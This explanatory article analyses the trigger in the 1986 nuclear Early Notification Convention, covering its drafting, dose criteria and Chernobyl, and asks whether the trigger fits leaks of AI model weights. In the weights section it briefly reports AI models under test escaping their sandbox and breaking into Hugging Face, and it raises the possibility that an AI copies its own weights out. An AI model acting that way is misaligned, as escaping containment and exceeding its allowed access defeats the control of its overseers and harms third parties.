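# Should states be warned of leaked AI weights only when the leak may affect them? The trigger of the 1986 Early Notification Convention applied to digital leaks

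## What is the 1986 Convention, and what happens when AI weights leak?

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a treaty that requires states to warn one another of a nuclear accident only if the radioactive release may reach another country and matter for safety there. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation in which states cooperate on the civil uses of nuclear energy. The trigger of a duty to notify is the condition that must hold before the duty arises. The Convention has an effect trigger, which depends on actual or possible consequences in another state.

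Developers can also lose control of the dangerous files that make up an advanced AI system. Governments have begun to talk about warning each other of AI incidents, and the nuclear treaty is an obvious model. But its trigger may not suit files, which do not spread the way fallout does.

### Chernobyl and the treaty

Reactor No. 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and governments abroad learned of it from their own instruments. On Monday 28 April, a worker arriving for his shift at the Forsmark nuclear plant in eastern Sweden set off a radiation alarm. The dust on his shoes had come from 900 miles away, according to a Bowdoin College course page. The plant's managers could not find the source and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, the Kyiv Post recounts, before the wind direction and readings from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland pointed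 to a source in the east. For six hours, Time magazine reported, Soviet officials told the Scandinavians that nothing unusual had happened. At 9 p.m. a Moscow newsreader read out a four-sentence statement that confirmed an accident and a damaged reactor but gave neither the time of the accident nor any figure for the release. The White House spokesman said that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels, UPI (1986) reported that day. Nearly three days had passed before the Soviet Union disclosed the accident, and fallout had spread across Europe.

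In 1984 the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft. Negotiators used them as the basis for the Convention and finished in four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the agency's director general, what the new agreement would have changed in April, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The IAEA's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted the Convention by consensus on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, along with a second treaty on emergency aid. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately.

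The Convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the day of adoption, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records, and the treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Four are international organisations, including the World Health Organization. Kyrgyzstan, the newest party, joined in autumn 2025.

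### What a notification is for

Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the state of origin notifies the states that may suffer the consequences of an accident. The state of origin is the one with jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity where the accident happened. According to the preamble, notification is needed because states must have information as early as possible to minimize radiological consequences across borders.

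The state of origin must first notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, the states that are or may be physically affected, as well as the IAEA itself, of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The agency then informs the other parties and member states. The state of origin must also promptly send the relevant details it has: the quantity, composition and height of the release, current and forecast weather, monitoring results, protective measures taken outside the site, and the release's expected behaviour over time. It must update this information at intervals and, if an affected state asks for more, respond promptly as far as is reasonably practicable. Every party must keep a contact point available around the clock.

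Most of the information on that list helps governments forecast fallout. A government that knows how high the plume rose and where the wind is blowing can estimate where and when fallout will come down. Sweden had none of this information on 28 April. Its National Institute of Radiation Protection received reports of raised radiation at around 10 a.m., and a task force met half an hour later, according to the institute's *Chernobyl* (1986). Staff took measurements all over the country, and the authorities temporarily restricted grazing because cows that eat contaminated grass pass the contamination on in their milk. The response was quick, but by then, more than two days after the explosion, radioactive dust was already on the ground in Sweden. A call from Moscow on 26 April might have let the same people prepare their measurements and advice to farmers before the dust arrived.

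A state does not admit liability by notifying others of an accident. No article of the Convention deals with fault or compensation. The state of origin must report the cause, if it knows or assumes one, but as part of the information that helps other states limit the damage. Compensation was still disputed in 1986. West European governments claimed losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly from contaminated food. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for determining liability. Blix said only that the IAEA might take up the "difficult" question later. Three years later, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1989), a body in which mostly industrialised countries cooperate on nuclear matters, still listed liability towards third parties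 as work in progress, apart from two treaties already concluded.

A practical argument for this separation is that a government has a reason to delay a warning if it expects the warning to count as a confession. But the protection is incomplete. Recipients may use the information without restriction unless the sender supplies it in confidence, and the Convention does not stop an injured state from relying on openly supplied facts in a later claim.

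### Weights and how they leak

An AI system like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer trains the system on large amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights in small steps to improve the outputs, and then stores them as files. To run the system, a computer loads the files and uses the weights to calculate a response to a user's request. Customers normally don't receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse some of them, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the system without those controls.

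For the purpose of a warning duty, a leak is any loss of exclusive control over the weights. Outsiders may break into the developer's network and copy the files, or an employee with access may take them. Somebody may publish them by accident, for instance by leaving a storage server open to the internet. An AI system might also copy its own weights out. Part of that last scenario happened in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing exploited a flaw in another company's software, got from their closed test environment onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* describes an intrusion by running systems and does not mention OpenAI's weights leaving its own machines, so the incident was not a leak in this sense.

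Deliberate publication is not a leak either. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an article in the policy newsletter Transformer, observes that Chinese companies currently tend to do this and argues that it risks spreading dangerous capabilities to non-state groups. The article also describes distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's model to copy some of that model's abilities. The competitor keeps exclusive control of its files.

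Copying weights leaves the original in place, as with any other file. When someone steals radioactive material, a container is missing, but a developer whose weights someone has copied still has a working model and may discover the theft only from network records, or not at all. The size of the files slows a thief down a little. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in just under half an hour. Each further copy requires little more than the storage space it occupies.

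Nobody can reliably recall copies of leaked weights. A developer can ask websites to take the files down, and the police can seize a computer, but a copy on an unplugged drive gives no sign that it exists. A thief who claims to have deleted every copy cannot prove it.

The holder still needs computing power. If each chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, the two-terabyte model just described needs about fifteen of them to hold its weights, and more to serve many users at a useful speed. Such equipment is expensive, but it is a small fraction of what training takes, and someone with leaked weights can skip training. According to Transformer, Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told his investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. The chips also don't have to be nearby.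 Michael Kratsios, a senior US official, said the developer of the Chinese model Kimi had trained it on American chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand.

Running the model also takes skill. Someone has to divide it among the chips and supply the software that applies the weights in the right order, which the thief may not have stolen with them. For a large model, this probably takes a competent engineering team rather than a lone amateur, so a state or a company could use a leaked frontier model sooner than most criminals could.

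### The gap in the law, and the question

The 1986 Convention covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, from listed sources such as reactors, fuel-cycle plants, waste facilities and nuclear transports. It does not apply to AI, so a state has no duty under it to notify anyone when the weights of its leading AI company leak, and applying the 1986 trigger to weights is an analogy.

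No other treaty in force appears to oblige states to report weight leaks to one another, though this is hard to prove. The closest arrangement is a planned channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*), and it was still a plan in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the line will allow each country to notify the other promptly of serious incidents with its own superintelligence models (quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). Allowing the two governments to warn each other does not yet oblige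 them to do so, and the channel leaves out every other state. Whether a weight leak would count as a serious incident will depend on terms the two sides still have to work out.

In their October 2026 essay *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin say that binding and verifiable agreements between the two are a long way off. A more immediate obstacle, they add, is that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. If a company doesn't report a leak, Washington may not know about it and so can't warn other states.

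A duty to warn other states of leaked AI weights would need a trigger, and the one chosen in 1986, possible effects on other states, relies on geography. A radioactive release starts at a known place, and wind and water carry it towards some countries and away from others, so the state of origin can estimate which countries it may affect. Leaked weights have no such path. Within an hour of the theft, a copy may be in any country or may not have left the building, and the state of origin will often be unable to tell which. If the mere possibility of effects abroad were enough, almost every serious leak would meet an effect trigger, but hardly any would if the state had to name a country likely to suffer. An event trigger, which depends only on what happened at the source, such as weights leaving a developer's control, would spare governments that guesswork but oblige them to report leaks that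 make no difference abroad.

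## What must be true before a state has to notify?

Under Article 1 of the IAEA's 1986 Convention, a state has to notify others of a nuclear accident only if five conditions are all met. If any one is missing, the state has no duty to notify, however serious the accident is for its own population.

| Condition in Article 1 | Source or effect | How certain it must be |
|---|---|---|
| There is an accident | Source | It has happened |
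| It involves a listed facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control | Source | It does |
| Radioactive material escapes | Source | It has escaped or is "likely" to |
| The release crosses an international border | Effect | It has crossed or "may" cross |
| The release matters for radiological safety in another state | Effect | It "could" matter |

### Conditions at the source

The Convention does not define an accident. A broken pump or an operator's mistake clearly counts, but it is less clear whether sabotage and military attacks do, since people usually call something an accident when nobody intended it. The IAEA's safety standards are separate from the Convention and address cause directly. In a plan for revising its main standard on emergencies, the IAEA (2025) explains that the requirements apply whether the cause is a natural event, a human error, a mechanical failure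 or a nuclear security event, which includes sabotage. The Convention has no such clause, and a rule for AI weights that borrowed its wording would need one because many leaks would be thefts.

The accident must also involve a listed facility or activity. The list covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those in power plants, ships, submarines and satellites. It also covers fuel-cycle plants, waste facilities, nuclear transport and storage, and radioisotopes, the radioactive forms of elements that are used in hospitals, farms, factories and laboratories and that power some spacecraft. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, so an accident with a warhead creates no duty to notify, even if fallout from it reaches a neighbouring state.

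A state's duty to notify also covers facilities of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so a government must notify others of an accident at a private company's plant just as it would for one at its own.

Finally, radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The duty can therefore arise before any escapes, when a warning is most useful to a neighbouring state. For instance, operators may have lost cooling to a reactor core and expect the core to melt within hours.

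### Conditions abroad

A state has to notify only if the release has crossed or may cross an international border and "could be of radiological safety significance" in at least one other country. That country does not have to be a party to the Convention.

"May" and "could" together set a low bar. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a release, a 20 percent chance that the wind would then carry it over the border, and, if it did, a 30 percent chance that the contamination would be significant. The chance of significant contamination abroad is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3.6 percent. The state still has to notify, because the release is likely and it is possible that it will cross the border and cause significant contamination.

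The word "likely" is stricter. Suppose the engineers expect to save the reactor and put the chance of a release at 10 percent, but any release would almost certainly contaminate the neighbouring country. The danger to the neighbour is nearly three times as great as before. Oddly, the state still has no duty to notify, at least on an ordinary reading of "likely", until the engineers raise their estimate. The Convention gives no percentages for these words, so a government could argue about the threshold, but it could hardly call a one-in-ten chance likely.

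The requirement that a release be significant is the main reason states need not notify others of small accidents. Instruments can detect radioactive material in amounts far too small to hurt anyone, and a release from a large reactor may well carry traces over a border, but traces alone do not oblige a state to notify. The Convention does not define significance, so it is unclear how much more than a trace is needed. Delegations already criticised this gap during the drafting.

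In practice the state of origin makes the first assessment, since it has the data from the plant. But the duty under Article 1 does not depend on that state's opinion, so a government that wrongly concludes that nobody abroad is at risk may be in breach. Other parties can do little to correct the mistake in time. Under Article 11, the parties to a dispute must first consult each other. If they do not settle it within a year, any of them can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one side has opted out of those procedures.

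### Who receives the notice and what it contains

When all five conditions hold, the state of origin must send a first notice under Article 2 to the IAEA and to the states that are or may be "physically affected". That phrase covers fallout but might exclude purely digital harm. The Convention sets no deadline in hours, but it requires this notice "forthwith", so a government can't wait until it has finished measuring the release.

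Under Article 4, the agency must pass the notice on to the parties, its own member states, any other state that may be physically affected, and relevant international organisations. A single threatened neighbour is therefore enough for almost every government to hear of the accident, including distant governments that it does not threaten. If there is no such neighbour, no government has to be told. The trigger thus determines whether there is a warning at all and has much less influence on how many governments receive it.

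Only the IAEA and the states that may be affected receive the details automatically. Other parties and member states must ask the agency for them.

Along with the weather, Article 5 requires the state of origin to report current and forecast hydrological conditions, such as the flow of a river, which a city downstream can use to decide when to close its water intake. The state must also report, as far as practicable, the probable physical and chemical form of the material. Radioactive xenon is a gas that stays in the air and disperses, while caesium attaches to particles that settle on pasture and get into milk. The two call for different advice to the public, even at the same level of radioactivity.

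Article 5 requires the state of origin to report only the data it has at the time. It does not have to install instruments or take new measurements, so a poorly equipped state can comply with a report that contains little data. A non-nuclear country that borders a nuclear state outside the Convention is worse off, because its neighbour has no duty to tell it anything. Under Article 8, that country can ask the IAEA to investigate the feasibility of a radiation monitoring system, so that it can at least detect a release itself.

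### Voluntary notices

Article 3 covers nuclear accidents that fall outside Article 1. States "may notify" others of these accidents to limit the radiological consequences, but they don't have to. Examples include an accident with a nuclear weapon, a release that will stay within the country, and an accident at a reactor that engineers still expect to save.

A government that is unsure whether its accident meets the conditions can use Article 3 to warn its neighbours without conceding that it had a duty to do so. But a voluntary notice creates fewer legal duties. The agency has to pass on a notice only if it was given under Article 2, and the sender has to supply the details listed in Article 5 only when it notifies under Article 2. A state that notifies voluntarily can send a single sentence. An affected state can ask for more, but the duty in Article 6 to respond promptly also applies only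 to states that are providing information under Article 2.

### How much radiation is significant?

The parties could define significance by amending the Convention, but they never have. A majority of them would have to request a conference, and two-thirds of all parties would have to adopt the amendment there. It would then bind only the states that consent to it. The IAEA and other organisations have instead partly defined the term through technical standards, which express it as a radiation dose.

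The IAEA's *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency* (2015), usually called GSR Part 7, defines a "significant transboundary release" as one that may cause doses or contamination beyond national borders above the standard's criteria for protective action, including restrictions on food and trade. On this reading, a release is significant for another state if that state would have reason to respond to it.

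The criteria are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. An average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources. Most of the criteria use the projected dose, the dose people would receive if nobody took protective action.

| Projected dose | Period | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mSv to the thyroid gland | First 7 days | Iodine tablets |
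| 100 mSv to the whole body | First 7 days | Sheltering or evacuation |
| 100 mSv to the whole body | First year | Temporary relocation |
| 10 mSv from food, milk and water | First year | Restrictions on local food, milk and water |
| 1 mSv from goods in international trade | One year | Restrictions on trade |

The highest whole-body figure is a hundred times the lowest. A government that counts a release as significant only if it would force people from their homes will therefore notify far less often than one that also counts a release that would make milk unsaleable. The definition in GSR Part 7 includes effects on food and trade, which supports using the lower figures. In its plan for revising the standard, the IAEA does not expect to change the numerical values unless there are new developments in radiation protection.

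Instruments cannot measure a projected dose, so emergency services need criteria they can compare with measurements. A draft IAEA safety guide explains how to set these operational criteria, which help officials decide when to take each protective action. An earlier guide, GSG-2 (2011), contains default values. If radioactive material on the ground produces 1,000 microsieverts an hour, people should evacuate or take shelter. At 1 microsievert an hour, they should stop eating local produce until officials have tested it.

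Measurements take time, however, and in the first hour there may be none from outside the plant. Operators therefore classify an emergency by what they can observe inside, such as a loss of cooling or a high radiation reading in the reactor building. GSR Part 7 has four classes for facilities:

- An alert means that staff need to assess the situation and prevent it from getting worse.
- A facility emergency calls for protective action on the site but not outside it.
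- A site area emergency calls for protective action on the site and preparations for action nearby.
- A general emergency calls for protective action both on and off the site.

These classes also help governments communicate. The IAEA's 2019 Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication describes how national contact points should report an emergency and its class to the agency, mainly through a protected website. GSR Part 7 gives a general emergency that could lead to a significant transboundary release as an example of a "transnational emergency", one that matters to more than one state. A general emergency declared near a border is therefore a strong sign that the state should notify, and the operator can declare one before anybody has modelled the plume's path. But the classes do not replace the conditions in Article 1, because a general emergency far inland may have no significant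 effect abroad, and a lesser emergency close to a border may get worse.

Neither the manual nor GSR Part 7 can change what the Convention requires. The manual is guidance. The safety standards bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in projects it assists. Otherwise, a government has to follow them only if it has made them part of its own law or accepted them in another agreement, even though GSR Part 7 consists of "requirements" and uses "shall" throughout. GSR Part 7 still carries considerable authority because thirteen international organisations sponsored it, as the IAEA notes in its draft guide. A tribunal deciding whether a release was significant would probably consult the dose criteria. But a government that kept silent about a projected dose of 8 mSv from food in a neighbouring country could still argue that the Convention contains no number and that the standard sets the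 limit at 10 mSv.

### The same release at two reactors

Suppose two identical reactors in different countries lose their cooling on the same morning. One is 20 kilometres from the nearest border and the other is 1,500 kilometres from it. Both operators declare a general emergency, and the reactors are about to release the same amount of radioactive material. At each site, the wind is blowing towards the nearest foreign country at five metres per second.

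Both cases meet the conditions at the source, because each country has had an accident at a reactor under its jurisdiction and a release is likely. Both releases may also cross a border. The plume from the nearer reactor would reach the border in a little over an hour, while the plume from the inland reactor would take about three and a half days and might arrive only as traces.

The two cases differ in significance. Suppose an unprotected person 20 kilometres downwind would receive 130 mSv in the first week, and that the dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5, a rough rule for a spreading plume. The inland reactor is 75 times as far from its border, so the dose there is about 650 times lower, or 0.2 mSv. People across the nearer border may have to evacuate. An hour is very little time for that, so the state with the reactor near the border must notify at once, before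 the release begins.

For the inland state, the result depends on the dose from food. Suppose that eating unrestricted local produce for a year would add five times the dose of the first week. People just across the border would then receive 1 mSv from food, which is a tenth of the criterion for restricting food but equal to the criterion for international trade. Whether the state has to notify depends on which criterion its officials use to judge significance, and the Convention does not specify one.

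Their estimate of the release may also be wrong. If the release were ten times larger, the dose from food across the distant border would reach 10 mSv, the level for restricting local produce. Rain could have the same effect on a small area by washing the material out of the air. After Chernobyl, Swedish authorities restricted grazing more than 1,000 kilometres from the reactor. Since Article 1 requires only that a release "could" be significant, an inland state that cannot rule out the higher dose should notify. If its officials can rule it out and regard 1 mSv as insignificant, they may evacuate everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant without having to tell any other government.

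## Why did the drafters choose effects abroad as the test?

In the summer of 1986, several delegations tried and failed to require notice whenever a government had to protect its own population from an accident. The negotiators started from an older text that already used effects abroad as the trigger, and much of their argument was about nuclear weapons rather than the trigger.

The IAEA's Board of Governors, its executive body, ordered the drafting on 21 May. Government experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August under a Dutch chairman, Ambassador van Gorkom. One of their three working groups dealt with Article 1. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains their draft, five rival proposals for Article 1 and a summary of the final debate. The experts approved the draft by consensus, so a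 few determined delegations could have held it up.

### The test came from older guidelines

In May 1984, two years before Chernobyl, experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, drew up the guidelines that became the basis for the Convention. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), an event is reportable if a release might cross or has crossed an international boundary and "could be of radiological safety significance", and Article 1 of the Convention uses almost the same words.

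The guidelines, which advised neighbouring states that wanted to make their own agreements, also contained a more practical rule. A plant operator's emergency plan sets out when to alert the authorities outside the site. Those authorities prepare for an emergency planning zone, the area around the plant where people may need protection. If the plan calls for an alert and the zone extends into a neighbouring country, the state of origin should notify that country immediately. The state doesn't have to forecast the path of a plume, because the zone is mapped before the accident and it is easy to tell whether the operator has raised the alert. The experts expected that the notice would normally go out before anyone needed protective measures.

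This rule would not have helped Sweden in April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated more than 135,000 people from within 30 kilometres of Chernobyl, according to a Ukrainian statement in the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987). No planning zone would have reached Sweden, over 1,000 kilometres away. A treaty for distant states as well as neighbours needed a wider test, so keeping the general one made sense. But the drafters did not replace the practical rule. On the last day, Argentina's expert complained that the draft did not reflect all the guidelines' recommendations, and he wanted technical committees to continue the work on reportable events.

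### Triggers based on what happens at home

Early in the negotiations, Italy's expert proposed an event trigger, under which states would have to report any accident that caused a significant release, whether or not the material left the country.

On 14 August, the day before the meeting ended, Italy joined Austria and Switzerland in proposing a compromise. Their draft kept possible effects abroad as one ground for notification and added a domestic-measures trigger, met when a state took emergency measures to protect its own population. Because the draft joined all the conditions with "or", a literal reading would have required notification of any release. But the Swiss expert made clear that the intention was for a state to notify others of any accident that had led it to protect its own people from radiation.

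The IAEA summarised his reasons. Because the weather is unpredictable, a country that the plume seems likely to miss may still need its measuring teams, and early notice gives it time to get them ready. Governments could use the information to counter speculation in the press and reassure the public. Giving notice would also help the state of origin protect its tourist industry and trade. The Swiss expert also complained that the draft required radioactive material to have actually entered another state, which was too late for an early warning. That was unfair, since Article 1 also covers material that may cross a border later. But a government that expects the plume to stay within its borders still doesn't have to notify anyone who could check that forecast.

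The Dutch expert preferred a slightly different test. He argued that if a country's own regulations called for an extensive response outside the site, that alone made the accident important enough to count as one with possible significant effects abroad. The ground added by the Austrian, Italian and Swiss draft depended on measures a government had actually taken, so a government could have delayed its duty to notify by delaying the evacuation. The Dutch test depended on what the regulations required, so a slow response would have made no difference. But a country with lax regulations would have had to report fewer accidents.

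Either test would have applied to Chernobyl once the authorities had to evacuate people, without anyone having to predict that fallout would reach Scandinavia. The 1984 guidelines offer some support for treating protective measures at home as a sign of danger abroad. According to them, a neighbouring state should not normally have to act earlier or more strictly than the state with the accident. If that is right, an accident that requires no protective measures at home will rarely require any in a neighbouring state.

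If a reactor stands near a border, however, and the wind carries the whole plume across it, people abroad may need protection when nobody at home does. That is presumably why the three states kept effects abroad as a separate ground. A domestic-measures trigger would also produce notices about accidents that could not hurt anyone abroad, such as a small release that forces a town to evacuate a few streets. Such a notice puts little burden on the recipient, but the sender may lose income if foreign tourists and buyers of its food stay away.

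Australia accepted the wording of Article 1 but wanted governments to interpret it generously, with a presumption of notification. Its expert considered this consistent with an existing duty to notify under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Italy's expert was more precise, saying that the obligation should remain until it became clear that the accident would not affect other states. This wording is close to the adopted text, in which "may" and "could" already set a low threshold. The presumption would matter most in the first hours, when a government that knows little about the release could otherwise claim to have no evidence of danger abroad.

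Australia also read "accident" to include terrorist attacks and sabotage. Its expert said the term was meant to be comprehensive, but nobody wrote this into the treaty.

| Position in 1986 | When the duty would arise | Does the state have to assess effects abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first proposal | An accident causes a significant release | No |
| Austria, Italy and Switzerland | The state takes emergency measures for its own population, or effects abroad are possible | Not once it has taken such measures |
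| Netherlands | National regulations call for an extensive response outside the site | No |
| Australia, reading of Article 1 | Effects abroad are possible, with doubts resolved in favour of notice | Yes, but only to justify silence |
| Adopted text | A release may cross a border and could be significant in another state | Yes |

### The state of origin as judge

In August Italy refused to join the consensus on Article 1. Its expert objected that the duty would depend on the state where the accident had happened judging that the release had effects across a border and that they were significant. The Dutch expert likewise said that this state would decide, at least at first, what counted as significant and how likely another state was to be affected. In September Italy's delegate, Zanone, added that such assessments take time and are always uncertain, which defeats the purpose of a prompt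 warning.

The Soviet response to Chernobyl supported this objection. Boris Shcherbina, the Soviet deputy premier who had led the government's investigation, said Moscow had delayed because officials did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would leave the country, the Los Angeles Times reported. Whether or not this was the real reason, a government could give the same explanation under Article 1.

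Soviet officials were not the only ones to underestimate how far fallout could travel. Nijpels, who spoke for the Netherlands in September, said that until then people had thought that an accident at a nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away could not affect his country. Governments had misjudged this kind of question despite having years to think about it, and an effect trigger relies on officials to judge it correctly within hours of an accident.

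The drafters also dropped an article that would have required affected states to send their own contamination measurements to the IAEA, which could then have distributed them to other affected states. Under it, the agency could have shared readings like those at Forsmark even if the state of origin had said nothing. According to Argentina's expert, the drafters left the article out because of a legal argument that information from two sources about the same accident might overlap.

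The American expert saw an advantage in giving the responsibility to one state. The state with the accident is the best informed about it, and if several states shared the duty, they might argue about it during a crisis. This is a good reason to have the state of origin send the notice, but a weaker reason to make the duty depend on that state's assessment of effects abroad. Under the Dutch test, the same state would have sent the notice without having to assess those effects.

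### Requests for a definition

Switzerland, Portugal and Canada also complained that "radiological safety significance" was not defined. The Swiss expert pointed out that European countries had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and he expected them to do the same with the new term. He wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define it in concrete, uniform terms. Portugal hoped that the Board or the September conference would find better wording, and Canada asked the Board to clarify the term.

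Luxembourg, which had no nuclear plants of its own but lay near one of the world's largest, also called the threshold insufficiently precise. Austria wanted a consistent worldwide definition of the threshold as soon as possible after the treaty's adoption. Sweden's expert suggested that neighbouring states could agree on "well-defined trigger levels" among themselves. The American expert considered the draft fully adequate without additional arrangements.

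With an agreed number, officials would have known what to look for, and other states could have checked afterwards whether a government should have notified them. But a number would not have resolved Italy's main objection, because the state of origin would still have had to estimate the dose in another country to know whether it had a duty to notify.

In his closing statement, the chairman called the standardisation of terms and measurements a high priority. He also said that some proposals on "the threshold and triggers for notification" might need further study, at the IAEA or elsewhere.

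### The dispute over nuclear weapons

The dispute that nearly prevented agreement was about which accidents the treaty should cover, not how serious their effects had to be. On 11 August, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a "full-scope" Article 1 that would apply to any nuclear accident, including one with a nuclear weapon. Their draft kept the effect trigger, so the treaty would still apply only if radioactive material could cross a border and matter for radiological safety outside the state of origin.

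Iran submitted its own draft, which explicitly named nuclear weapons and weapon tests. It referred to a "transfer" of radioactive material that could be significant to other states, rather than a release across a border. In September Iran's delegate explained that the consequences of an accident could also reach other regions through exports and the food chain. A country might thus import contaminated food even if the plume never came near it.

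The United States opposed including weapons. Its expert argued that weapons accidents and testing posed too little danger to the public to justify detailed duties, and he also cited national security. India's expert answered that if weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, those states would have virtually nothing to report. He added that a prompt notice need not reveal any secrets, since other countries only had to know that an accident had happened so that they could protect people.

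Two later proposals were softer. Mexico wanted the parties to promise only that, in accidents outside the treaty's scope, they would not act against its purposes. Spain suggested letting each state notify others of such accidents as it saw fit. The experts still had not agreed by the evening of 14 August. The next morning several of them, including Iran's, asked the chairman to try again. He and the head of the working group consulted the main participants and the nuclear-weapon states, and returned with the text that became Article 3, on voluntary notices.

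This was a real concession for the United States, whose expert had been instructed until the day before to oppose any reference to weapons, explicit or implied. The Soviet, British and Chinese experts also said that their governments would give notice of weapon accidents, and by the end of the September conference all five nuclear-weapon states had promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Japan's expert still hoped that states would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation.

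Article 3 allowed the experts to finish that afternoon, but Italy did not get what it wanted, because notice of an accident with no effects abroad remained voluntary.

### Why the effect trigger survived

The best argument for the effect trigger was the purpose of the treaty. The American expert wanted the Convention to focus on possible effects across borders from the facilities that posed the greatest risk, which were reactors and fuel-cycle plants. He also thought it reasonable to tie the contents of a notice directly to reducing harm to health and the environment. If an accident cannot harm anyone abroad, foreign governments have nothing to protect their people from, and a duty to notify them would serve some other purpose, such as public confidence in nuclear power. Italy's expert openly wanted the treaty to help win public support, because he doubted that his government could go on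 developing nuclear power without it.

The American argument works for accidents whose effects will certainly stay within the country where they happen. It is less convincing when nobody knows yet where the material will go, which is when a warning is most useful.

Some experts also objected that the Austrian, Italian and Swiss draft exceeded their mandate from the Board. Italy's expert replied that the Board's decision was hardly a precise mandate. He noted that it referred to accidents "with possible transboundary effects" and did not require those effects to be significant. The IAEA's provisional agenda for the September conference, issued in June, used the same phrase.

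Italy's opponents had a fair objection to its first proposal, which would have covered releases that could not affect another country, but their case against the compromise was weaker. An accident that forces a government to protect its own population may well affect other countries until someone has shown that it won't, so using those protective measures as a sign of possible transboundary effects was arguably within the mandate.

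Finally, the experts had less than four weeks and needed consensus. Seven states had put their names to the full-scope draft, but only three to the draft with the domestic-measures trigger. Most delegations that were unhappy with the result still preferred a limited treaty soon to a better one later. Iran's expert had threatened to block agreement and Spain's had said that his country would not join without full coverage, but both gave way. India's expert called the drafts "flawed by congenital defects" but did not block agreement. In September Blix described the outcome as "the common denominator that was achievable today".

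### The Dutch appeal in September

The Netherlands had accepted Article 1 in August on the understanding that it implicitly covered any accident that called for an extensive response outside the site. Other governments probably did not share this view. Italy had rejected the article because it contained no such rule.

The Dutch government does not seem to have relied on it. At the September conference it called on IAEA members to report voluntarily "all nuclear accidents which lead to an off-site emergency response", according to the Los Angeles Times. It would have had little reason to ask if Article 1 had already obliged them to do so. Nijpels told the conference that the text was the result of mutual concessions and perfectly acceptable to his government, but that the Netherlands strongly favoured including all significant accidents in Article 1.

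The conference left the text unchanged and referred the proposals to the Board for later discussion. Austria joined the consensus on the final document because the referral kept its own proposal under discussion, as its delegate explained in the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1987). Italy also joined and said it would sign the Convention, but maintained that states should notify others of every accident, even one whose effects stayed within their own territory.

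## How has the trigger worked in real accidents?

Few accidents since 1986 have been serious enough to test Article 1, and no court appears to have ruled on whether a state should have notified others of an accident. The evidence therefore comes from what governments did and how they explained it. Chernobyl predates the treaty, but the Soviet government explained its silence in much the same terms as Article 1.

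### Chernobyl

The Los Angeles Times reported that Soviet authorities left it unclear whether the Convention would have made any difference if it had been in force in April 1986.

Had the Convention been in force, it would probably have required the Soviet Union to notify other states of the Chernobyl accident. On the morning of 26 April 1986, radioactive material was escaping from the damaged reactor, so the duty depended only on whether the material might cross a border and could matter on the other side. Poland, the nearest foreign country, was more than 400 kilometres away, a distance that a wind of five metres per second covers in about a day. Officials who knew that the core was open to the air could not have ruled out significant fallout there, so the duty would have arisen on the first day, whether or not they realised it.

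The Convention might not have produced an earlier warning. Deputy Premier Shcherbina maintained that officials had not realised contamination would leave the country. If that was true, they would have concluded in good faith that they had nothing to report. If it was an excuse, other governments could have disputed it only afterwards, because on 26 April they had not heard of the accident.

A domestic-measures trigger would have required the Soviet Union to notify other states by the afternoon of 27 April, when it evacuated Pripyat, the town next to the plant. That was about 31 hours before the announcement on Moscow television. Fallout was already close to Sweden that afternoon, but Swedish officials would have known what to look for before the alarm went off at Forsmark.

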